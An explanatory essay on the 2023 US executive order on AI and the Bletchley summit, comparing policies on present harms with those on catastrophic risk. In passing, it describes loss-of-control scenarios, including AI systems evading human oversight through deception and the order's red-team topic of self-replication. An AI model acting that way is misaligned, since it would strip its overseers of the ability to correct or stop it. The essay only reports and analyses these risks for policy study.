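# Present harms and catastrophic risk in the 2023 US executive order on AI and the Bletchley summit

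## Two framings of AI risk and the events of autumn 2023

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI) on 30 October 2023. Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI, at a summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened at Bletchley Park. The same day, US Vice President Kamala Harris argued in a London speech that "AI safety" had to cover harms already happening. US and British officials were worried both about systems that employers, hospitals and police forces were already using, sometimes badly, and about disasters that more capable systems might cause or make possible. The two governments had to divide their attention, and whatever legal powers they had, between these concerns.

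### Present harms, catastrophic risk and existential risk

Present harms are harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, fraud, wrongful arrest, intimate deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and wrongly denied benefits. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes many cases. In one, hundreds of US hospitals adopted a commercial model that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An independent study found that the model predicted less well than its designer had claimed, and that its false alarms caused "alert fatigue". In another, a company fitted its delivery vans with AI cameras to judge how safely its drivers drove. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and drivers lost bonuses as a result.

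Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes or enables harm on a very large scale, for example through biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), includes the example of a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire a biological weapon.

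Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. An engineered pandemic that killed millions would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential. The usual existential scenario is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that humanity might lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

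The categories overlap because the first is defined by when harms happen and the other two by how large they are. A framing is the choice of which harms a policy presents as the problem, and an official can frame the same technology either way. Disinformation, cyberattacks and deepfakes appear in both framings. Biden listed disinformation with fraud and bias as societal harms, while Sunak listed it with cyberattacks as something criminals might use AI for. A thief who uses AI to break into one company's network does present harm, while an automated tool that found and exploited weaknesses in thousands of networks at once could do catastrophic harm by the same means. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described deepfake "nudification" apps, which abusers were using mostly against women, and the same techniques could fabricate a president's voice during a military crisis.

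### What each framing implies for government

The present-harms framing starts with a person whom a system has wronged and the organisation that used it on them, such as a landlord, a lender or a police force. The state's job is then to enforce that person's rights. The Blueprint's five principles follow this approach by setting out what people should have: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and an explanation when a system affects them, and a person to turn to when it fails. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) reported that senior officials expected enforcement sector by sector, with the health department looking at AI in medicine and the housing department at discrimination in housing prices. On this view, it hardly matters how advanced the system is. The Blueprint applies its principles to any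 automated system that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access to critical services, and notes that simpler tools also do such harm.

People who start from catastrophic risk want government to act before a model is released, because compensation afterwards is of little use against a catastrophe. They focus on the developer and on what the model can do, whoever uses it. They are concerned mostly with "frontier AI", which the UK government's introduction for summit participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models then available. Sunak argued for state testing on the grounds that only the developers were then checking their own models, that commercial rivalry pushed them to move fast, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. In commentary published that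 July by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on security policy, Caleb Withers pointed out that there was no straightforward way to find the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. He took this as a reason to welcome outside testers, and it is also a reason for some caution about a test that finds no dangerous capabilities.

People concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophic risk both want AI systems tested before release. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights calls for such testing and includes a decision not to deploy the system among the possible outcomes. Its tests differ from those for catastrophic risk, though, because they check a system against its intended use, in its real setting, after consultation with the communities it will affect. A system can pass one kind of test and fail the other. A hospital's triage software may wrongly assess some groups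 of patients even if it is useless to a terrorist, and a chatbot that treats all its users alike may still help one of them to culture a pathogen.

### Where each framing stood by mid-2023

The White House released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, after a year of public consultation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) presented the Blueprint as an answer to bias in decisions about hiring, housing, health care and credit. A disclaimer in the document stated that it was non-binding and did not constitute US government policy. A person wronged by an algorithm therefore could not rely on it in court, but could still use the older civil rights and consumer laws.

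The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had ordered the work in a 2020 statute, but *AI RMF 1.0* is a voluntary resource for organisations in any sector. Its core consists of four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is usually counted as a present-harms document, and its first example of a negative impact is a threat to civil liberties. But its chapter on risk, *Framing Risk* (2023), also advises organisations to stop developing or deploying a system where "severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present".

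A definition in the same chapter helps to explain why the two camps found it hard to settle their differences. NIST treated risk as a composite of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. If an analyst multiplies the two, a harm that is certain to happen and has a magnitude of 1,000 ranks equal to one with a probability of 0.001 and a magnitude of 1,000,000. Many present harms have a probability close to 1 because they have already occurred. Nobody had a measured probability for the extreme risks, and Sunak himself acknowledged that some experts thought loss of control would never happen. If the probability of the second harm were 0.01, its risk would be ten times that of the first, and if it were 0.0001, a tenth. NIST advised that a failure to measure a risk implies neither that it is high nor that it is low, which is sound but gives a government no way to rank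 the two harms.

Advocates of the catastrophic framing gained ground quickly in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had collected 27,565 signatures by 5 May. On 30 May, the signatories of a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but the sentence did not propose what governments should do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According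 to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble acknowledged "a broad spectrum" of urgent risks and explained that people found the most severe ones hard to raise.

When Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless referred to the experts' warning of the week before. The warning was probably not the only reason for the summit, since Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May.

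On 21 July 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). It published them in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team their models, which means running structured tests in which people try to make a system fail or cause harm. The tests were to cover topics from both framings: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons; offensive cyber skills; the effects of letting a model use tools and control physical equipment; a capacity to "self-replicate"; and bias and discrimination. The companies also promised to prioritize research on societal risks. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden described the commitments as "real" and "concrete".

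The companies' commitments about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. The red-teaming pledge therefore did not help people already harmed by existing products. The companies also did not agree to the pause that the March letter had called for. The White House described the commitments as a first step and wrote that new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement would have to follow.

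### What an executive order and a summit declaration can do

Biden acted by executive order rather than waiting for a new law. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and Congress does not vote on it. The president can use one to make departments write guidance, hire staff, run tests, change what they buy and meet deadlines. He can also tell them to use powers over private companies that Congress has already granted, but he cannot give himself new ones. The Supreme Court set that limit in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised it. An order alone therefore cannot create a new crime, a new right to sue or a new budget. A later president can revoke it in a day, although regulations that agencies have completed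 in the meantime take longer to undo.

Biden's order was also limited by its definition of "agency", which excludes the independent regulatory agencies. Congress has given these agencies some independence from the White House. They include the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues deceptive business practices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Biden could encourage them to act but did not command them to. This gap mostly concerned present harms, because these agencies routinely handle consumer fraud and lending discrimination.

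A summit declaration has even less force. States normally bind themselves in law through treaties, whereas a declaration is a political promise that no court will enforce. Its signatories can agree on a vocabulary, commission studies, schedule the next meeting and give one another a text to quote later. Sunak sought only the first international statement on the nature of the risks, and at home he declined to "rush to regulate" a technology that, he argued, lawmakers did not yet fully understand. Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity* argued that the declaration's blandness had made it possible for China, the United States and the EU all to sign. China did not join the summit's more specific proposal on testing models.

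### Timeline, June to November 2023

- **7 June.** Sunak announced the summit during a visit to Washington.
- **21 July.** Seven US companies made their voluntary commitments.
- **24 August.** The British government named the place and the dates in the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*.
- **4 September.** The UK government published five objectives and announced a focus on risks from the most powerful systems.
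- **12 September.** Eight more companies joined the US commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) disclosed that an executive order was in preparation.
- **19 September.** Ministers reported to Parliament in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).
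- **25 September.** The UK government issued its introduction to the summit, with misuse and loss of control as the two main topics.
- **11 to 25 October.** The Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society held preparatory events.
- **26 October.** Sunak announced a British AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models, and released official analyses of AI risk.
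- **30 October.** Biden signed Executive Order 14110. On the same Monday the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, announced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Both came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the group had started in May.
- **1 November.** The summit opened, the participating governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, and Harris spoke in London.
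- **2 November.** The summit closed with Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, and with a chair's statement from the UK government that confirmed an international scientific report on frontier AI. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* set out the new body's task.

### What to look for in the texts

Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that critics complained before the summit began that Sunak dwelt on speculative dangers at the expense of real ones. A text's priorities show more clearly in which harm the drafters named, who had to act on it, by what authority, and by when. The number of paragraphs devoted to each kind of harm is poor evidence of those priorities.

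The documents of 2022 and 2023 differ widely in who must act, on what authority, and by when. The Blueprint named present harms in great detail and addressed everyone who designs or uses an automated system, but it could not compel anyone and set no deadline. The commitments that seven companies agreed with the White House in July 2023 named self-replication and bias in the same short list. The companies were bound only by their own consent and had to start immediately, though only with models they had not yet released. A single clause in an executive order can do more for the people at risk than either document if it requires a named official to finish a task within a fixed number of days under a statute already in force.

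## The executive order's rules for the most capable models

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to make companies report to the government on their most powerful models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for this. Most of the rest of section 4, which deals with AI safety and security, required federal agencies to produce guidelines, studies and plans.

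### Which models the order covered

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, defines these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels. Such a model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety.

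The definition gives three examples of dangerous performance. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets. Or it might permit the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two are misuse, in which a person intends the harm, but loss of control can happen without a malicious user. Biden included loss of control in a definition with legal consequences four days after Sunak had treated it as very unlikely.

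A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous capabilities. This is sensible, because users sometimes get around safeguards and a thief who copies a model can remove them. The definition did not cover the fairness of a model's output. Software that wrongly rejected thousands of prospective tenants would normally fall outside it, since such programs are usually small and have a single purpose.

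### What companies had to report

A company that was developing a dual-use foundation model, or had shown an intent to develop one, had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them. The weights are the model's parameters after training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company had to share the results of its red-team tests and describe what it had done to make the model safer. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

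Section 3(d) defines red-teaming broadly. Its examples of flaws include "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as unforeseen behaviour and possible misuse. NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for such tests, and companies were then to report results based on that guidance. For the interim, the order listed the subjects on which a company had to report any red-team results it had:

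- whether the model lowered the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and help to develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

The seven companies had accepted a very similar list in July, but theirs included bias and discrimination. Under the interim list, a company did not have to report discriminatory outputs it found in its own tests. Biden dealt with discrimination in other parts of the order, mainly through agencies that enforce civil rights law.

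Despite the word "require", section 4 also did not oblige developers to run any of these tests or to hold back a model that did badly in them. A developer could therefore have disclosed less by running fewer tests.

### The thresholds in numbers

It is hard to know what a model can do before it exists, but a company can work out in advance how much calculation its training will use. The drafters therefore chose a compute threshold, an amount of training calculation above which a rule applies. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A computing cluster was covered if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined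 theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster capable of exactly 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed. Real training is slower because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the same run would take 29 days. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision then common in training, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them.

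A common rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the software works backwards to correct the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about one-sixteenth of the threshold. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 238 trillion tokens.

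Larger models were also below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September, it cited Epoch's work and wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The first general-purpose model that public estimates put clearly above the threshold appears to have been xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order. The drafters had aimed the rules at the next generation of models, which in effect exempted every model the public was using in 2023.

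The biological threshold was closer to the amount of computation developers were using in practice. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, reported using about 10^24 operations to train the largest version of ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024. That is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

Compute thresholds become less effective as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, recommended a threshold of 10^26 operations to a Senate subcommittee, but he also listed more efficient algorithms among the drivers of AI progress that were growing exponentially. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model whose published scores were close to those of leading American models. V3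 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek was outside the Commerce Department's reach, but an American company could have used the same methods. Some newer models also do much of their calculation while answering a question, which a threshold for training compute does not count.

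The case for the threshold is partly practical. A company knows roughly how much computing it has bought before it begins to train, but it can't test a model for dangerous capabilities until the model exists. The number was also provisional, because Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. And the burden on a company whose model was harmless was small, since it only had to file a report. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the work, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 of them.

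These points are a good answer to the concern that the rule would burden small firms, but a weaker answer to the risk that a smaller model would prove dangerous and go unreported. The lower limit for biological models applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. A general chatbot trained on many biology papers would still have been subject to the higher limit.

Commerce also tried to remove some ambiguities. Its proposed rule counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one. The department dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in a single data centre, but raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

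### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in response to the Korean War. The act gives the president broad powers to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defence (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Congressional Research Service). Truman and Eisenhower used it to put defence contracts ahead of other orders, and Trump used it to obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

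The legal objection is that Biden stretched this statute too far. In *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argued that the Act exists to secure the supply of tangible goods in a crisis, while section 4.2 collects information about a threat that is still speculative. She also thought that Trump exceeded the Act when he ordered meat-processing plants to stay open, and that Biden did so when he used it to address a shortage of baby formula. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* proposed requiring Congress to approve new interpretations of the law.

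The Commerce Department based its answer on section 705 of the Act. That section allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, and it expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The department argued in the Federal Register that manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and satellites, and would need to build dual-use foundation models into such products to remain competitive. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were making these models and whether further action was needed to stimulate their development. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable, because an accident with a weapon could kill people, and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate the models. Finally, it needed the red-team results to prepare the defence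 industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

Tucker (2024), in *Testimony before the House Financial Services Committee*, argued that the Act promotes the health of the whole economy, civilian as well as military. His argument was general, but if it is right, the case for reading the statute narrowly is much weaker.

Commerce probably had the stronger argument on a single survey, because section 705 is broadly worded and the department had used it to survey many other industries. Its argument for requiring quarterly reports indefinitely on the safety of commercial products was weaker, because such reports look more like supervision than an industrial study. No court decided the matter before Trump revoked the order.

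The choice of statute also affected the balance between present harms and catastrophic risk. The Act's definition of national defence includes military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon fits this definition much more easily than biased hiring software does. Biden could compel reports about catastrophic risk partly because Congress had already passed a law he could use, but he had no equally convenient power to make developers disclose what they knew about discrimination.

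Biden based the rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Commerce had to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The regulations would also require foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their foreign customers' identities. The interim threshold was again 10^26 operations.

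### Biosecurity, open weights and fabricated images

Section 4.4 covers biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop these weapons, and to recommend rules for training, releasing or using models that could be misused this way. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

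The most practical measure concerned companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. An attacker with a design from an AI model would still need the physical material, and might order it from such a company. Companies can screen orders by comparing each one with a database of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Biden directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a framework to encourage this screening. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had to require grant recipients, as appropriate and within the law, to buy only from providers that follow the framework. This gave providers a commercial reason to screen without a new statute. A customer with private money could still use a provider that did not screen.

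Section 4.6 covers models with open weights, which anyone can download. Publishing weights helps independent researchers, including those who work on AI safety, but it also lets users remove a model's safeguards. Alstott warned the senators that once a developer has published a model in full, its spread "essentially cannot be stopped". Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to him on the risks, benefits and possible policies, but he did not restrict publication.

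Section 4 also covered one present harm directly. Under section 4.5, Commerce had 240 days to report on methods of labelling AI-generated content and of preventing AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance would follow, and federal agencies would later receive instructions for labelling their own official content. Section 4.5 did not require companies to report or change anything, so it bound the makers of image generators much less than section 4.2 bound developers of models that did not yet exist.

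### What agencies had delivered by January 2025

On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due in the first year on time, more than one hundred in all. This was the administration's own assessment, and an action could count as complete when an agency had published a draft or sent out a form.

The Commerce Department met section 4.2's 90-day deadline by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days early, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. On 9 September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing the one-off survey with a permanent system in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

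Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. The bureau would keep the answers confidential, so the public normally would not learn about a dangerous model reported to the government. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

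The other products were mostly advice. The Office of Science and Technology Policy published its framework for screening nucleic acids in April 2024. In July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency responsible for the inquiry into open weights, reported too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

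Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, largely to do the testing and guidance work that the order had given to NIST, though Section 4 does not mention such an institute. Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023. In April 2024 the department chose Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), published in the conservative magazine The Federalist, attacked the appointment because of Christiano's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and in which many people give high priority to the risk of AI catastrophe. It also accused the administration of overregulating AI products before they reached the market.

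The institute had no power to make companies hand over their models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on how to evaluate them. Later that year it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The published results mainly covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, so the testers' priorities were close to those of section 4.2, although the companies took part voluntarily.

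### Who shaped section 4

The fullest public allegation of outside influence is in a letter of 13 September 2024 from Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Writing to Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its research on national security, Cruz alleged that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order, and section 4 in particular. He cited a Politico report that a senior RAND scientist and some colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order, and a RAND spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was hostile to the order and presented it as part of a plan to censor Americans. He also ignored the thresholds when he stated that officials could monitor every company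 considering an AI model.

Cruz also claimed that the order included all six recommendations from a senior RAND official's testimony to Congress. The official was Alstott, who testified on 19 September 2023 and spoke for himself. Comparing his recommendations with section 4 only partly supports Cruz's claim.

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 contains |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters, but above a threshold about ten times higher for chips of 2023; identity checks concern foreign customers |
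| Developers of models above 10^26 operations should maintain security against theft and leaks | Developers above the same threshold report what security they have |
| Independent assessors should examine such models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers report the results of their own red-team tests |
| Companies and government should have a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No equivalent |
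| Sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines should know their customers | A framework encourages customer screening, with federal grants as the lever |
| Genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, should undergo screening | The same framework covers screening, but the order sets no length |

Section 4 covers five of the six subjects, mostly in a weaker form. The best evidence of a connection is that Alstott gave the same figure, 10^26, six weeks before the order, although he may have been repeating a number that officials were already discussing. He had worked at both the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, so ideas could have travelled in either direction. The largest difference is that Alstott suggested the government could hold back unsafe models, while Biden required only information.

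Critics also pointed to RAND's donors. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy was a foundation with a large programme on AI risk. Its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Matheny sat on the trust that oversees the company. The recorded uses of the gift include a training programme, a graduate school and research on China, and the order does not appear in the record.

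The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) also reported that Matheny, during his time in the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper did not examine the drafting of the order and acknowledged that donors often support people who already share their views.

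## The executive order's provisions on discrimination, fraud and work

Biden began the order, published in the Federal Register, by warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, weaken competition and pose risks to national security. Present harms take up most of sections 6, 7 and 8 and much of section 10. But the new reporting duty he placed on private companies applied to AI developers and owners of computing clusters, and it concerned national security, which he had listed last.

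### Instructions, encouragement and existing law

Where Biden wrote that a cabinet secretary "shall" do something, the secretary had to do it, because a president can dismiss a secretary who refuses. Under section 13(c), however, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a tenants' union could not sue over a missed deadline. Some of the instructions also required very little. Under section 6, agency heads "shall consider" encouraging employers to adopt the Labor Department's advice, so an agency head could comply by considering the idea and deciding against it.

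The independent regulators, by contrast, "are encouraged" to consider using their powers, "as they deem appropriate".

Landlords, lenders and employers remained subject to civil rights and consumer laws that Congress had passed decades earlier. Section 2(e) states that using AI does not excuse an organisation from its legal obligations. This was already true, so in practice the section served as a warning to firms and a sign to enforcement officials that the White House would support them.

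| Section | Action | Who acts | Verb | Deadline | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) | Make developers report on models above the compute threshold | Secretary of Commerce | "shall require" | 90 days | Defense Production Act |
| 4.2(c) | Propose rules on foreign customers of cloud companies | Secretary of Commerce | "direct" | 90 days | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
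| 4.4(b) | Make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA from sellers that screen orders | Agencies that fund life sciences | "shall" | 180 days after the screening framework | Conditions on federal grants |
| 4.5(a) | Report on labelling AI content and preventing intimate deepfakes | Secretary of Commerce | "shall submit" | 240 days | No statute cited |
| 6(b) | Publish principles for employers | Secretary of Labor | "shall" | 180 days | No statute cited |
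| 7.1(b) | Report on AI in criminal justice | Attorney General | "shall" | 365 days | No statute cited |
| 7.3(a) | Publish guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors | Secretary of Labor | "shall publish" | 365 days | No statute cited |
| 7.3(c) | Issue guidance on tenant screening | Secretary of Housing and Urban Development | "shall" | 180 days | Fair Housing Act, Fair Credit Reporting Act |
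| 7.3(c) | Issue guidance on tenant screening | Director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | "is encouraged to" | 180 days, not binding | The same two acts |
| 8(a) | Protect consumers from fraud and discrimination | Independent regulators | "are encouraged" | None | Their existing powers |
| 10.1(b) | Issue rules for agencies' own use of AI | Director of the White House budget office | "shall issue" | 150 days | Two AI statutes, of 2020 and 2022 |

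*By the Numbers* (2023), from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, is the most detailed count of the order's requirements and lists 150. About two-thirds are in sections 4, 5 and 10, which cover safety, innovation and the government's own use of AI. In section 4, 90 per cent of the requirements had deadlines, compared with 64 per cent in section 7 on civil rights and 50 per cent in section 6 on workers. The difference matters because the institute's earlier research had found that agencies carried out requirements with deadlines considerably more often than those without, or at least that outsiders could more often confirm it.

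The counts are rough because a single requirement can be a meeting or a regulation, and because the institute's text and charts are inconsistent about which section has the most. Its line-by-line tracker gives firmer figures for section 4, where 27 of 30 requirements have a deadline. Across the whole order, the largest group by topic was hiring AI specialists into government, rather than bias or bioweapons, with 21 requirements.

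### Workers, police and public benefits

Section 6 gave most of its tasks to the Labor Department. Within 180 days, the Secretary of Labor had to report on whether programmes such as unemployment insurance could support people who lost their jobs to AI, while the president's Council of Economic Advisers reported on AI's effects on the labour market as a whole. The department also had 180 days to publish principles for employers on job losses, pay, health and the data firms collect about staff. It published the principles in May 2024 and more detailed best practices that October, both of which were voluntary.

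One clause of section 6 was firmer because it was based on an existing statute. Under it, the Secretary of Labor had to issue guidance making clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work, as the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires. For example, if monitoring software records a worker as idle whenever she stops typing, and payroll deducts that time, her employer has underpaid her for any time she spent reading a contract for work. She could claim those wages with or without the guidance.

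The order gave the Attorney General 90 days to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices and 365 days to report to the president on AI in criminal justice. The report had to cover sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, forensic analysis, prison management and predictive policing, including software that uses old crime records to mark neighbourhoods as "hot spots". It had to recommend safeguards and limits on use, and identify where AI could make police work more efficient and accurate. The Justice Department published the report in December 2024, about seven weeks before Biden left office.

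Most American police forces belong to cities, counties and states, so Biden could not order them to change their methods. He might have attached conditions to federal police grants, as he did with research grants for buyers of synthetic DNA, but section 7.1 does not mention such conditions. The section did not directly help anyone whom local police had arrested because of a faulty face match.

States and localities also run many benefit programmes that the federal government pays for. Section 7.2 gave the Department of Health and Human Services 180 days to publish a plan for state and local use of automated systems in such programmes, and gave the Department of Agriculture, which oversees food assistance, the same time to issue guidance. The plan had to promote regular checks for unjust denials, and both documents had to cover appeals to a human reviewer. The Agriculture Department's guidance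 also had to cover auditing and, if necessary, correcting the logic behind an individual decision. Both departments published their documents at the end of April 2024.

### A tenant-screening tool under section 7.3(c)

Section 7.3(c) covers software that landlords use to screen tenants. Such a tool might combine an applicant's credit history, eviction records and criminal record into a score, and recommend refusing anyone below a cut-off. The Secretary of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to issue guidance on how these tools can violate the Fair Housing Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and other laws. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was only encouraged to issue such guidance. The split was awkward because the bureau helps to enforce the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the housing department does not.

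The housing department announced its guidance on 2 May 2024, a few days after the deadline. The guidance explained how the department read the law but created no new duties for landlords or software companies. An applicant whom the tool had rejected could already complain to the department or sue under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act also covers policies that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group.

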